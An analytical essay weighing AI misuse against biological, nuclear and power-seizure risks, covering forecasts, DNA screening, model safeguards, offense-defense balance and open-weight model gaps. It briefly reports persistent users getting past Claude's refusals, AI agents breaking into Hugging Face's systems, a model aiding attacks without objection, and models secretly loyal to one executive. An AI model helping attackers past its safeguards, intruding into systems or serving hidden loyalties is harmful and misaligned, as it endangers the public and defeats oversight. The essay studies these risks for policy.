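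There are reasons to doubt both groups. According to a reader's comment on the summary, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written reference page, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to advances in AI that then happened, while specialists had given 24.6%. If this is right, superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the risk that AI would kill people.

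Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the experts and superforecasters were less susceptible to this, but nobody had tested it.

The comparison between AI and pathogens is even less reliable. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, another of the institute's summaries, reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. But the organisers feared that discussing engineered pathogens, AI's closest rival as a priority, might spread dangerous information. They therefore asked about catastrophes from these pathogens only in a separate survey, without the months of debate that the forecasters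 could have about AI.

More importantly for misuse, Ord's 10% estimate is for "unaligned" AI. MichaelA, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that this term is ambiguous. It might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that faithfully obey a tyrant. Ord mostly discusses an AI system seizing control of the future, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He mentions "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" as another threat, but MichaelA can't tell whether Ord gave it a share of the 10%, thought it negligible or left it out.

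Ord may have counted dictatorships built with AI among the "other" human-made dangers in his table. He put the total risk from that group at 1 in 50, and it includes dystopias as well as nanotechnology, contact with aliens and radical scientific experiments. If every AI dictatorship belongs there, the risk from them is below 2%, which is less than his 3.3% for engineered pandemics. We can't be sure he divided the risks this way, but anyone who cites his 10% for AI as a reason to worry about terrorists and dictators is probably using an estimate of the risk from loss of control.

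The tournament's figures measure catastrophe by deaths, so they exclude a permanent tyranny that keeps its subjects alive. They also don't separate deaths that people use AI to cause from deaths that AI causes against everyone's wishes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey on biology is the closest thing to a forecast of misuse. Its median answers imply that AI as good as a top team of virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. But the survey covers only one kind of misuse, and such an epidemic is thousands of times smaller than the catastrophes in the tournament.

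### How worried are AI researchers about misuse?

According to 80,000 Hours, AI Impacts in 2023 asked 1,345 people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern eleven possible outcomes deserved, from none to extreme. Of these, 73% said the chance that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, "e.g. engineered viruses", deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

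Both figures were higher than those for either of the survey's two outcomes about AI systems with the wrong goals. So although forecasts of extinction from AI mostly concern loss of control, worry about misuse was if anything more common among people who build AI.

But the survey doesn't show how AI ranks against other technologies, because it asked only about AI. Even within AI, the share of people concerned about an outcome is a poor guide to how bad it would be. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, worried the most people, at 86%. Few of them can have thought that deepfakes would do more damage than an engineered plague. They may have thought deepfakes were more likely, and the survey paper acknowledges that its results can't separate likelihood from severity.

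The question about dangerous groups also used an engineered virus as its example. Someone who was very worried about biological weapons but indifferent to everything else about AI could honestly have ticked "extreme concern". Their answer would count as evidence that AI is dangerous, even though estimates of biological risk include the same deaths.

### Counting the same deaths twice

Writers differ on whether to count deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks under AI or biology. Ord's talk covers language models that help terrorists make pathogens in its discussion of pandemics, while 80,000 Hours covers the same danger in its profile of AI misuse. Either choice is reasonable, because such an attack needs both a model and a laboratory. But a large figure for AI from one source and a large figure for biology from another may include the same deaths, so comparing them as though they were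 separate is misleading.

Suppose that over the next 20 years there are five ways in which a catastrophe could happen, all equally bad and with these invented probabilities:

- an engineered pandemic in which AI plays no part: 0.7%
- an engineered pandemic that AI helps someone cause: 2.0%
- a seizure of power with AI: 0.6%
- a nuclear war in which AI plays no part: 1.2%
- a nuclear war that an AI-assisted cyberattack sets off: 0.5%

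Added together, these come to 5%. The table shows three ways to divide them between technologies.

| Where the shared cases go | AI | Biotechnology | Nuclear weapons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the weapon | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Under AI | 3.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Under both | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 7.5% |

AI is last in one row and first in the others, although every row describes the same world. Counting the shared cases under both headings makes the total 50% larger than the real risk. This double counting favors AI most, because AI can contribute to almost any kind of attack, whereas a nuclear warhead contributes only to nuclear attacks. Electricity would rank even higher by the same method, because it plays a part in nearly every modern weapon, but nobody concludes that philanthropists should make it their first priority.

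AI's marginal risk is the risk that would disappear without it. Suppose that half of the people who used AI to cause a pandemic would have managed it anyway. AI's contribution to pandemics would then be 1% instead of 2%. Marginal risk is a much better measure than whether a terrorist used AI, but the shares for different technologies don't add up to the total either. If an attack needed both AI and synthetic DNA, removing either one would have prevented it, so each is counted as responsible for all the deaths.

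A funder can't remove a whole technology, so what matters is how much risk an extra grant would remove. In the same invented world, suppose that $10 million spent on making models refuse dangerous requests would remove 1% of the risk from AI-assisted pandemics, which is 0.02 percentage points. The same money spent on checking orders for synthetic DNA might remove 2% of the risk from all engineered pandemics, which is 0.054 percentage points. The DNA checks would then be the better use of the money, whether the deaths are attributed to AI or to biotechnology.

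Grants also affect each other's value. If DNA checks stopped half of all attempts, only half as many would be left for an AI model's refusals to prevent. So it would be a mistake to pick the best cause once and give it all the money.

Money spent on a smaller risk can do more good than money spent on a larger one. Ord rated the existential risk from nuclear war at only a hundredth of the risk from AI. But he also reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, pulled out, and that experts had to leave the field. A funder might now be able to rehire experienced people for a fairly modest sum, which could make a grant for this work unusually effective.

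The example has so far treated all catastrophes as equally bad, but Karnofsky's argument is mainly about permanent harm, and counting only that harm can reverse the result. If one engineered pandemic in 50 would permanently destroy civilisation, the DNA checks would remove about 0.001 points of permanent risk. If one AI-enabled seizure of power in five would become permanent, and $10 million spent on prevention removed 5% of the risk of a seizure, or 0.03 points, it would remove 0.006 points of permanent risk, more than five times as much. A funder who wanted to prevent as many catastrophes as possible would choose the DNA checks, while one who cared mostly about the very long term would choose the work on seizures of power. The weakest number here is the one-in-five chance that a seizure becomes permanent. If it were one in 50, as for pandemics, the DNA checks would prevent both more catastrophes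 and more permanent harm.

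## Is it better to guard the AI or the technologies it would be used with?

Checks on DNA orders reduce the danger from AI-designed pathogens without changing any AI model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most protection against misuse should work this way. They accept that people will misuse AI, but an attacker still has to get past email filters, security updates or the suppliers of biological materials. They would rather strengthen those defences than rely on AI models to refuse harmful requests. If they are right, a funder worried about misuse should mostly pay for biosecurity and computer security, and misuse gives little reason to make AI a separate priority.

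### Why not build a model that refuses?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts that the model doesn't have. In their example, a criminal wants to break into a large company. He uses AI to find employees who have posted personal details online, writes each of them a convincing email, and uses the passwords he collects to get into their accounts. A marketing firm might ask for the same research and the same kind of email, so a model strict enough to stop the criminal would be useless to the firm. Developers could give the model more information about users to help it judge their intentions, but hackers might then steal that private data.

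They think this limitation is inherent and that better training is unlikely to fix it, though they agree that refusals slow down casual attackers.

The argument against guarding the AI is stronger for fraudulent emails than for plagues. Most persuasive emails are innocent, but very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, and a company could check who those few are and serve them separately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a similar view that some outputs are harmful in themselves and developers can deal with them most efficiently when they build the model. Requests about routine lab work are still hard to judge without context, because growing cells is much the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon.

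Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI away from attackers for long. The methods for building it are widely known, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see nothing in AI that is comparably hard to get. A government that wanted to keep powerful AI from attackers would need to license models and restrict their publication, then tighten the rules each time training became cheaper. One leak or technical breakthrough could still defeat the effort.

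They prefer what they call resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and limit the damage. Their main example is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. People responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and rewards for reporting flaws, instead of restricting access to computers. The American government did try to restrict encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials reversed the policy, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

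Resilience is hard to achieve in practice, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, because it needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to cooperate and keep paying. Governments have a poor record at this, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies by himself. A screening law gives no protection until Congress passes it, and an unreliable safeguard on the model may be the main protection available until someone builds better defences.

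### How much risk does the AI add?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". To test a claim like that, we need to know AI's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor how people use them or recall copies. It has six steps:

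1. Say who would carry out the attack, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. Four of the studies, including those on biological and cyber risks, offered no evidence at step 4. They say the four studies aren't necessarily wrong, but don't by themselves show that open models increase the danger. For example, a model might give accurate information about pathogens that is also on Wikipedia. Fake sexual images of real people are different, because altered models let users do something new and existing defences are weak.

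The Boston laboratory trial provides the kind of evidence step 4 requires, and the small difference it found among beginners supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But measurements of marginal risk apply only to the models, users and defences tested, and Karnofsky's argument is about much more powerful AI. If a model could coach a beginner through every failed experiment, the comparison with the internet would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would then depend on step 5, and on whether attackers still had to pass through something that other people control.

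### DNA orders, vaccines and clean air

Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA. When a customer orders a sequence, a careful supplier compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. This screening works whether the design came from a textbook, a commercial model or an altered open-weight one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

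The White House introduced partial DNA screening requirements on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job unless an approved screening program has authorised it, apart from limited offline use. If a researcher breaks the rules, the entire institution can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

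Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would have the Commerce Department regulate the suppliers themselves. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in January, and several large DNA companies endorse it, according to Senator Cotton's office. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in 2027. The companies have a commercial reason to support a universal rule, since those that screen must compete with others that save money by not screening.

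Even a universal American rule would leave gaps. In remarks to *Science* that Wang (2026) summarises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticises the exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the new policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA from scratch. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda for talks between the American and Chinese governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of any supplier that sells to Americans. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

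*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. It wants over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that nine in ten of these recognise a dangerous order. A randomly chosen supplier then stops it 72% of the time. An attacker who tries three suppliers has a 63% chance of getting the DNA from at least one, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of them notices. So a lot depends on what happens after a supplier notices. The new policy requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which may matter as much as the refusals. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which suppliers are careless, and Sentinel Bio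 wants policies to keep that uncertain.

Vaccines and cleaner indoor air limit the damage if someone gets through. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and a new pathogen may spread for months before a vaccine exists. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light work on almost anything that spreads through the air. If each infected person would infect three others, the tenth round of infection would contain about 59,000 cases. If cleaner air halved the rate of transmission, it would contain 58. (The real benefit would be smaller, because people also infect each other at close range and in homes without such equipment.)

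| Protection | What it works against | Main gaps | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Attackers who need made-to-order DNA, with or without AI | Private buyers, older machines, foreign suppliers | Suppliers and their customers, and the government agency that tests them |
| Vaccines | Known diseases, and new ones after a delay | The first months of an outbreak | Mostly governments |
| Clean indoor air | Most airborne diseases, natural or deliberate | Close contact, other routes of infection | Building owners or governments |
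| Model safeguards | Misuse of the models that have them | Open-weight models, requests that look innocent | AI companies, and honest users whose requests they refuse |

Screening costs suppliers some money and AI developers almost none, but the White House made the duties of the agency that will set the screening standards subject to available funding. Refitting every school and office would cost far more, but it would also prevent ordinary flu and colds. Model safeguards are cheap by comparison and can stop an attacker before he orders anything, but in the United States they still depend mostly on company policy.

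For known pathogens that require synthetic DNA, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right. Congress could close the largest gap in American screening by passing an existing bill, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, most of which has little to do with AI.

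### Do the safeguards hold?

The cases that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026 show that model safeguards often fail against persistent users. Both the GTG-1002 hackers and the user linked to Chinese police eventually got what they wanted from Claude. People refused by one model can also turn to another. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers, who publish more of their models, have done worse at preventing their models from giving dangerous biological information.

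We can't work out a failure rate from these cases, because nobody can count the people who gave up after one refusal. In several cases the company's monitoring caught a user the model hadn't refused, so refusals are only one part of the protection. But monitoring may come too late, as it did with the surveillance system in Mali.

Downstream defences fail too. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past DNA suppliers' screening software. The researchers tested this only on computers and didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. The screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that someone has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them. So Narayanan and Kapoor are a little too confident when they say that defences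 against existing bioterrorism will also work against the AI-enabled kind, because that depends on people improving the defences as AI improves.

It's usually better to have both barriers, since each is imperfect. If a model's safeguards stopped half of all attempts and DNA screening stopped 70% of the rest, 15% would get through. In practice, the share would probably be higher, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely than average to get past the other. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected the largest benefit from combining the two.

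### Who gains when both sides have better AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have the best AI, because the same tools that help criminals find flaws in software help its owners fix them. Whether this works depends on the balance between attack and defence, roughly how hard it is to carry out a successful attack compared with preventing one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can reverse as both sides invest more.

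They compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good, since an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through Belgium.

In their simple model of software attacks, a system has N flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each side finds one flaw for every unit of effort until it has found them all. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders haven't. If attackers put in effort A and defenders effort D, and neither exceeds N, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D) ÷ N. The table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

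| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvements help defenders, because they miss too few flaws for attackers to keep gaining. Defenders also benefit if AI leads both sides to the same flaws. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and programmers add them all the time. Better tools will start to favor defenders only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them.

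The same model explains why a developer might release a strong model in stages. Suppose that each side can find 10 of 100 flaws, and a new AI raises this to 50 for anyone who has it. If everyone gets the AI at once, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25. If defenders get it first, the number falls to 5, because attackers still find only 10 and defenders have fixed half of those. When attackers get a similar model some months later, the number rises to 25 if defenders have made no further progress, but stays at 5 if they have fixed 90 flaws by then.

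Anthropic has tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing and OpenAI's grants for cybersecurity important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so they disagree with advocates of staged release less than it first appears. A delay of a few months can help a lot, but almost all of the benefit depends on defenders using the time.

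Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until organisations install the fix. In the example, a hospital that never updates its software is exposed to all 50 flaws that attackers have found, however many the manufacturer has repaired. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to poorly defended organisations, and notes that the result depends on companies investing in defence. The criminals whom Amazon described in 2026 looked for such targets. AI could make the largest technology companies safer while making schools and small hospitals less safe, so helping schools and small hospitals install updates may do more good than giving the largest companies even better tools. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

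Defenders have a harder task in biology. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight, and the list of possible pathogens is practically endless, so defences that deal with one pathogen at a time may never cover them all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one had helped to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may increase it. Clean air and DNA screening look better than a race to develop treatments, because each works against many pathogens.

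Where attackers would otherwise stay ahead, the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed this into a principle for governments and funders in *Differential technology development*. Their main example of a technology that reduces the risk from another is low-emission energy. Applying the principle requires people to predict which technologies will be dangerous and to have some influence over their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. For AI and biology, it would mean having reliable DNA screening before models can design new pathogens well, which a funder could pursue by paying to speed up the screening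 or to slow down the models.

### Weapons that nobody has invented yet

All the downstream defences so far are for attacks that people already understand. Governments know to watch synthetic DNA because biologists know how to build a virus from it. If AI helps someone invent a new kind of weapon, nobody may know which material to control until after the first attack. A safeguard on the AI might work earlier and could cover many weapons. 80,000 Hours, which worries about unforeseen weapons, recommends work on both sides, including models that refuse dangerous requests, access limited to vetted users, DNA screening, and AI that looks for suspicious purchases.

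Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten units of risk, six from known weapons with good choke points and four from weapons nobody has thought of. Downstream defences remove 80% of the risk from known weapons and none of the rest. Model safeguards remove 40% of both.

| | Known weapons | Unforeseen weapons | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Downstream defences only | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
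| Model safeguards only | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Both | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Downstream defences are a better choice than model safeguards if a funder can support only one. Once those defences exist, adding model safeguards still removes another 2.1 units, and about three-quarters of that reduction comes from unforeseen weapons.

The 40% may be too high, though. Developers train models to refuse particular kinds of request, which is hard to do for a weapon they haven't imagined. Identity checks, monitoring and limits on who can use the strongest models depend less on knowing the weapon in advance. None of these would restrain a government that runs its own AI, and governments are more likely than terrorists to invent something new. Some downstream defences, such as early-warning systems and clean air, also work against unforeseen weapons. So this reply to Narayanan and Kapoor has some force, but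 mainly for small groups that depend on a commercial model.

### When the user is the government

The argument for guarding the technologies rather than the AI is much weaker against a ruler with a loyal AI workforce. He doesn't need to order DNA or get past anyone's email filter. Soldiers and officials have stopped such rulers in the past by refusing to help. They are the downstream defence in this case, and he would replace them with AI.

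Some physical choke points remain, such as chips and electricity. A government could cut off the supply to a company that was planning to seize power, but a head of state with the same plan may control the supply himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule among the harms that matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. They would protect the free press, encourage competition and make powerful AI widely available. These measures could do a lot to stop a company from monopolising AI, or to help citizens notice a gradual takeover. They would do much less once the police and army relied on machines that obeyed one person. Before the government bought those machines, someone would have to establish that they would refuse an unlawful order, which requires working on the AI itself.

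## Do measures against terrorists make seizures of power easier?

To keep powerful AI from terrorists, a government can license developers, forbid them to publish their models, check every user's identity and read what users ask. It could also use all four measures to suppress opposition. Licences let it choose which companies may develop powerful AI, a ban on publication leaves everyone dependent on those companies, and the user records show what each citizen has asked. Exclusive access to the best AI is also one of the three things that Davidson and colleagues think would make a coup more likely.

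Measures against seizures of power can also make terrorism easier. If a company publishes its best model so that no president or chief executive can monopolise it, terrorists get access to it as well.

Checks on DNA orders and cleaner indoor air hinder terrorists without giving anyone more control over AI. Through monitoring, AI companies have caught government spies as well as criminals. The risk of making seizures of power easier comes mostly from rules about who may use strong AI and who may monitor its users.

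### Watching everyone

Bostrom (2019) arrives at the most extreme of these measures by ruling out milder ones. In his example of a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, secrecy and confiscation would both fail, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter people who expect to die.

Persuasion hardly helps either. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we have little idea how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, and the chance of that is about 8%.

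So the police would have to stop people before they act. In a thought experiment that Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI classifies what each wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something equally reliable, because a single state that refused could shelter someone preparing a plague. His second remedy is therefore global governance strong enough to make every state comply.

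Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether to build any of this. He accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he doubts that governments can wait until the threat is obvious, since the warning might last only days and the system would take years to build. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Designers could reduce that risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

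Both safeguards depend on who holds power later. A ruler who has filled the courts with his supporters can also fill the panel whose consent the system needs. Bostrom also says that, for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, one superpower strong enough to impose stability on everyone else would in theory suffice. That is close to what Caplan feared most when he estimated the chance of lasting totalitarianism.

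The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts the premise that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter defends Bostrom by pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of some technology could kill billions. As far as anyone knows, AI hasn't given a small group such a weapon, so for now Bostrom's argument supports at most some preparation.

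### Treating AI chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would control the AI instead of the population. They are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a technology entrepreneur. Their plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states has three parts:

- **Chips.** Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and keep track of where each one is. A chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone smuggled it abroad, or if it failed to receive regular authorisation.
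- **Models.** Companies would protect their models from well-funded terrorists and from employees who want to publish them. Countries would agree never to publish a model as capable as an expert virologist.
- **Users.** Models would refuse dangerous requests, and only people with a verified need, such as virologists, would get the riskiest help.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this to work forever. They want to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Their rule on virology may already be too late. OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on a written test a month after the strategy appeared. If that test defined the limit, open-weight models have probably passed it since.

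"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes giving one state a monopoly on the strongest AI and opposes nationalising AI companies. It predicts that if a country tried to dominate the world with AI, rivals would sabotage the project by hacking or even bombing its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it is describing the standoff rather than calling for attacks. The threat might protect countries from each other, but it would do much less for citizens whose ruler only wants to control them, because few foreign governments would risk a war to protect them.

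Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a different protection for citizens. A state could give each person a digital key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or rent out. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold their labour. This is an ingenious way to keep people's consent necessary after AI has taken their jobs, but the chip controls could undermine it. If chips need regular permission to run, whoever grants it can also shut down the chips of a newspaper or a rival party.

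Protecting models from theft creates a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies and governments to share information about dismissed employees who pose high security risks. Some of those employees would be spies. But if a model were secretly loyal to an executive, he could also use such a warning to discredit an engineer who had noticed.

### Does publishing models keep power in check?

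A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off any customer, and a government can order it to, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. A newspaper that a regime dislikes can therefore keep using an open-weight model. Independent researchers can search the model for hidden goals, and many businesses can sell access to it, so no single company can charge whatever it likes.

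The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

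Open-weight models are a better check on the power of companies than on the power of governments. A chief executive who wants to control everyone's access to AI loses much of his leverage if a free model is nearly as good. A dictator, however, gains a model that no foreign company can monitor or take away, and he can run far more copies of it than his critics can. If a regime has chips for a million copies and a newspaper has chips for ten, publishing the model gives both the same skill but leaves the regime with 100,000 times as much labour.

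### How long can restriction last?

Restrictions on closed models lose most of their value once open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this gap in *Open-weight models*. The best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, the latest overall figure Epoch had published by late November. Epoch compares the gap in May to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

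The gap is somewhat longer on hacking tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap grew after July.

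The true gap may be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models* reports that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some hosting services may run open models badly and make them look worse. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two institutes then tested a Chinese model that helped with attacks without objection and beat GLM-5.2, but was still far behind the leading American models.

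An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job, though, not the best one. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Withholding a model therefore seems to give defenders between four months and a year. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but not to refit a country's schools and offices to have cleaner air. A ban on publishing dangerous models could give defenders more time if it included China, where developers made the top-scoring open-weight models in these hacking tests. The White House has instead introduced a voluntary review of certain closed models. According to The Next Web, the review doesn't cover open models, whose use developers can't monitor.

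A short gap is better news for anyone worried about a seizure of power, because it limits how long a plotter could have much better AI than everyone else. But Epoch and AISI compare only models that outsiders can test, and companies may be using stronger ones internally.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic's staff and a few outside customers could use it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic then gave access for defensive work to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

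Anthropic chose them without an agreed standard for who should qualify, and voters had no say through any public body. AISI tested what the model could do, but AISI isn't a regulator and doesn't decide who may use a model.

The choice was sensible as a measure against criminals. Apple and Google maintain software that billions of people use, so one repair can protect a very large number of people. Google also builds rival AI models, so it had little reason to keep quiet if Anthropic misbehaved. But the arrangement let one company decide whose systems would be made safer first. A country with no organisation on the list had to rely on a foreign company's judgement about its security.

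The company's good intentions would also do little to stop a group planning a coup from bribing, threatening or infiltrating whoever controls access. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year showed how hard a government may press a company for different terms. Giving an official a veto over the list would make the company more accountable, but it would also give a would-be autocrat another way to keep strong AI from his opponents.

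Anthropic could have run a better process without publishing the model. It could have made its criteria public, let excluded organisations appeal, and set a fixed date for reviewing the restrictions.

### One project or several?

If a few companies holding the best models is risky, putting all the work into one guarded project might seem worse. But it would also leave terrorists with fewer places to steal from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.)

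A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, and might provoke China to try harder to steal its models. Forethought therefore thinks a single project is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves, such as terrorists, than from China. A government could get some of the same protection by requiring several companies to meet high security standards.

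The effect on power is clearer. Rival companies have the expertise to expose secret loyalties in a competitor's models, and a commercial reason to sell their best models instead of keeping them. A single project would have no rivals and no such reason to sell, and it would probably work more closely with the president. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though it is very uncertain about this. It thinks how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

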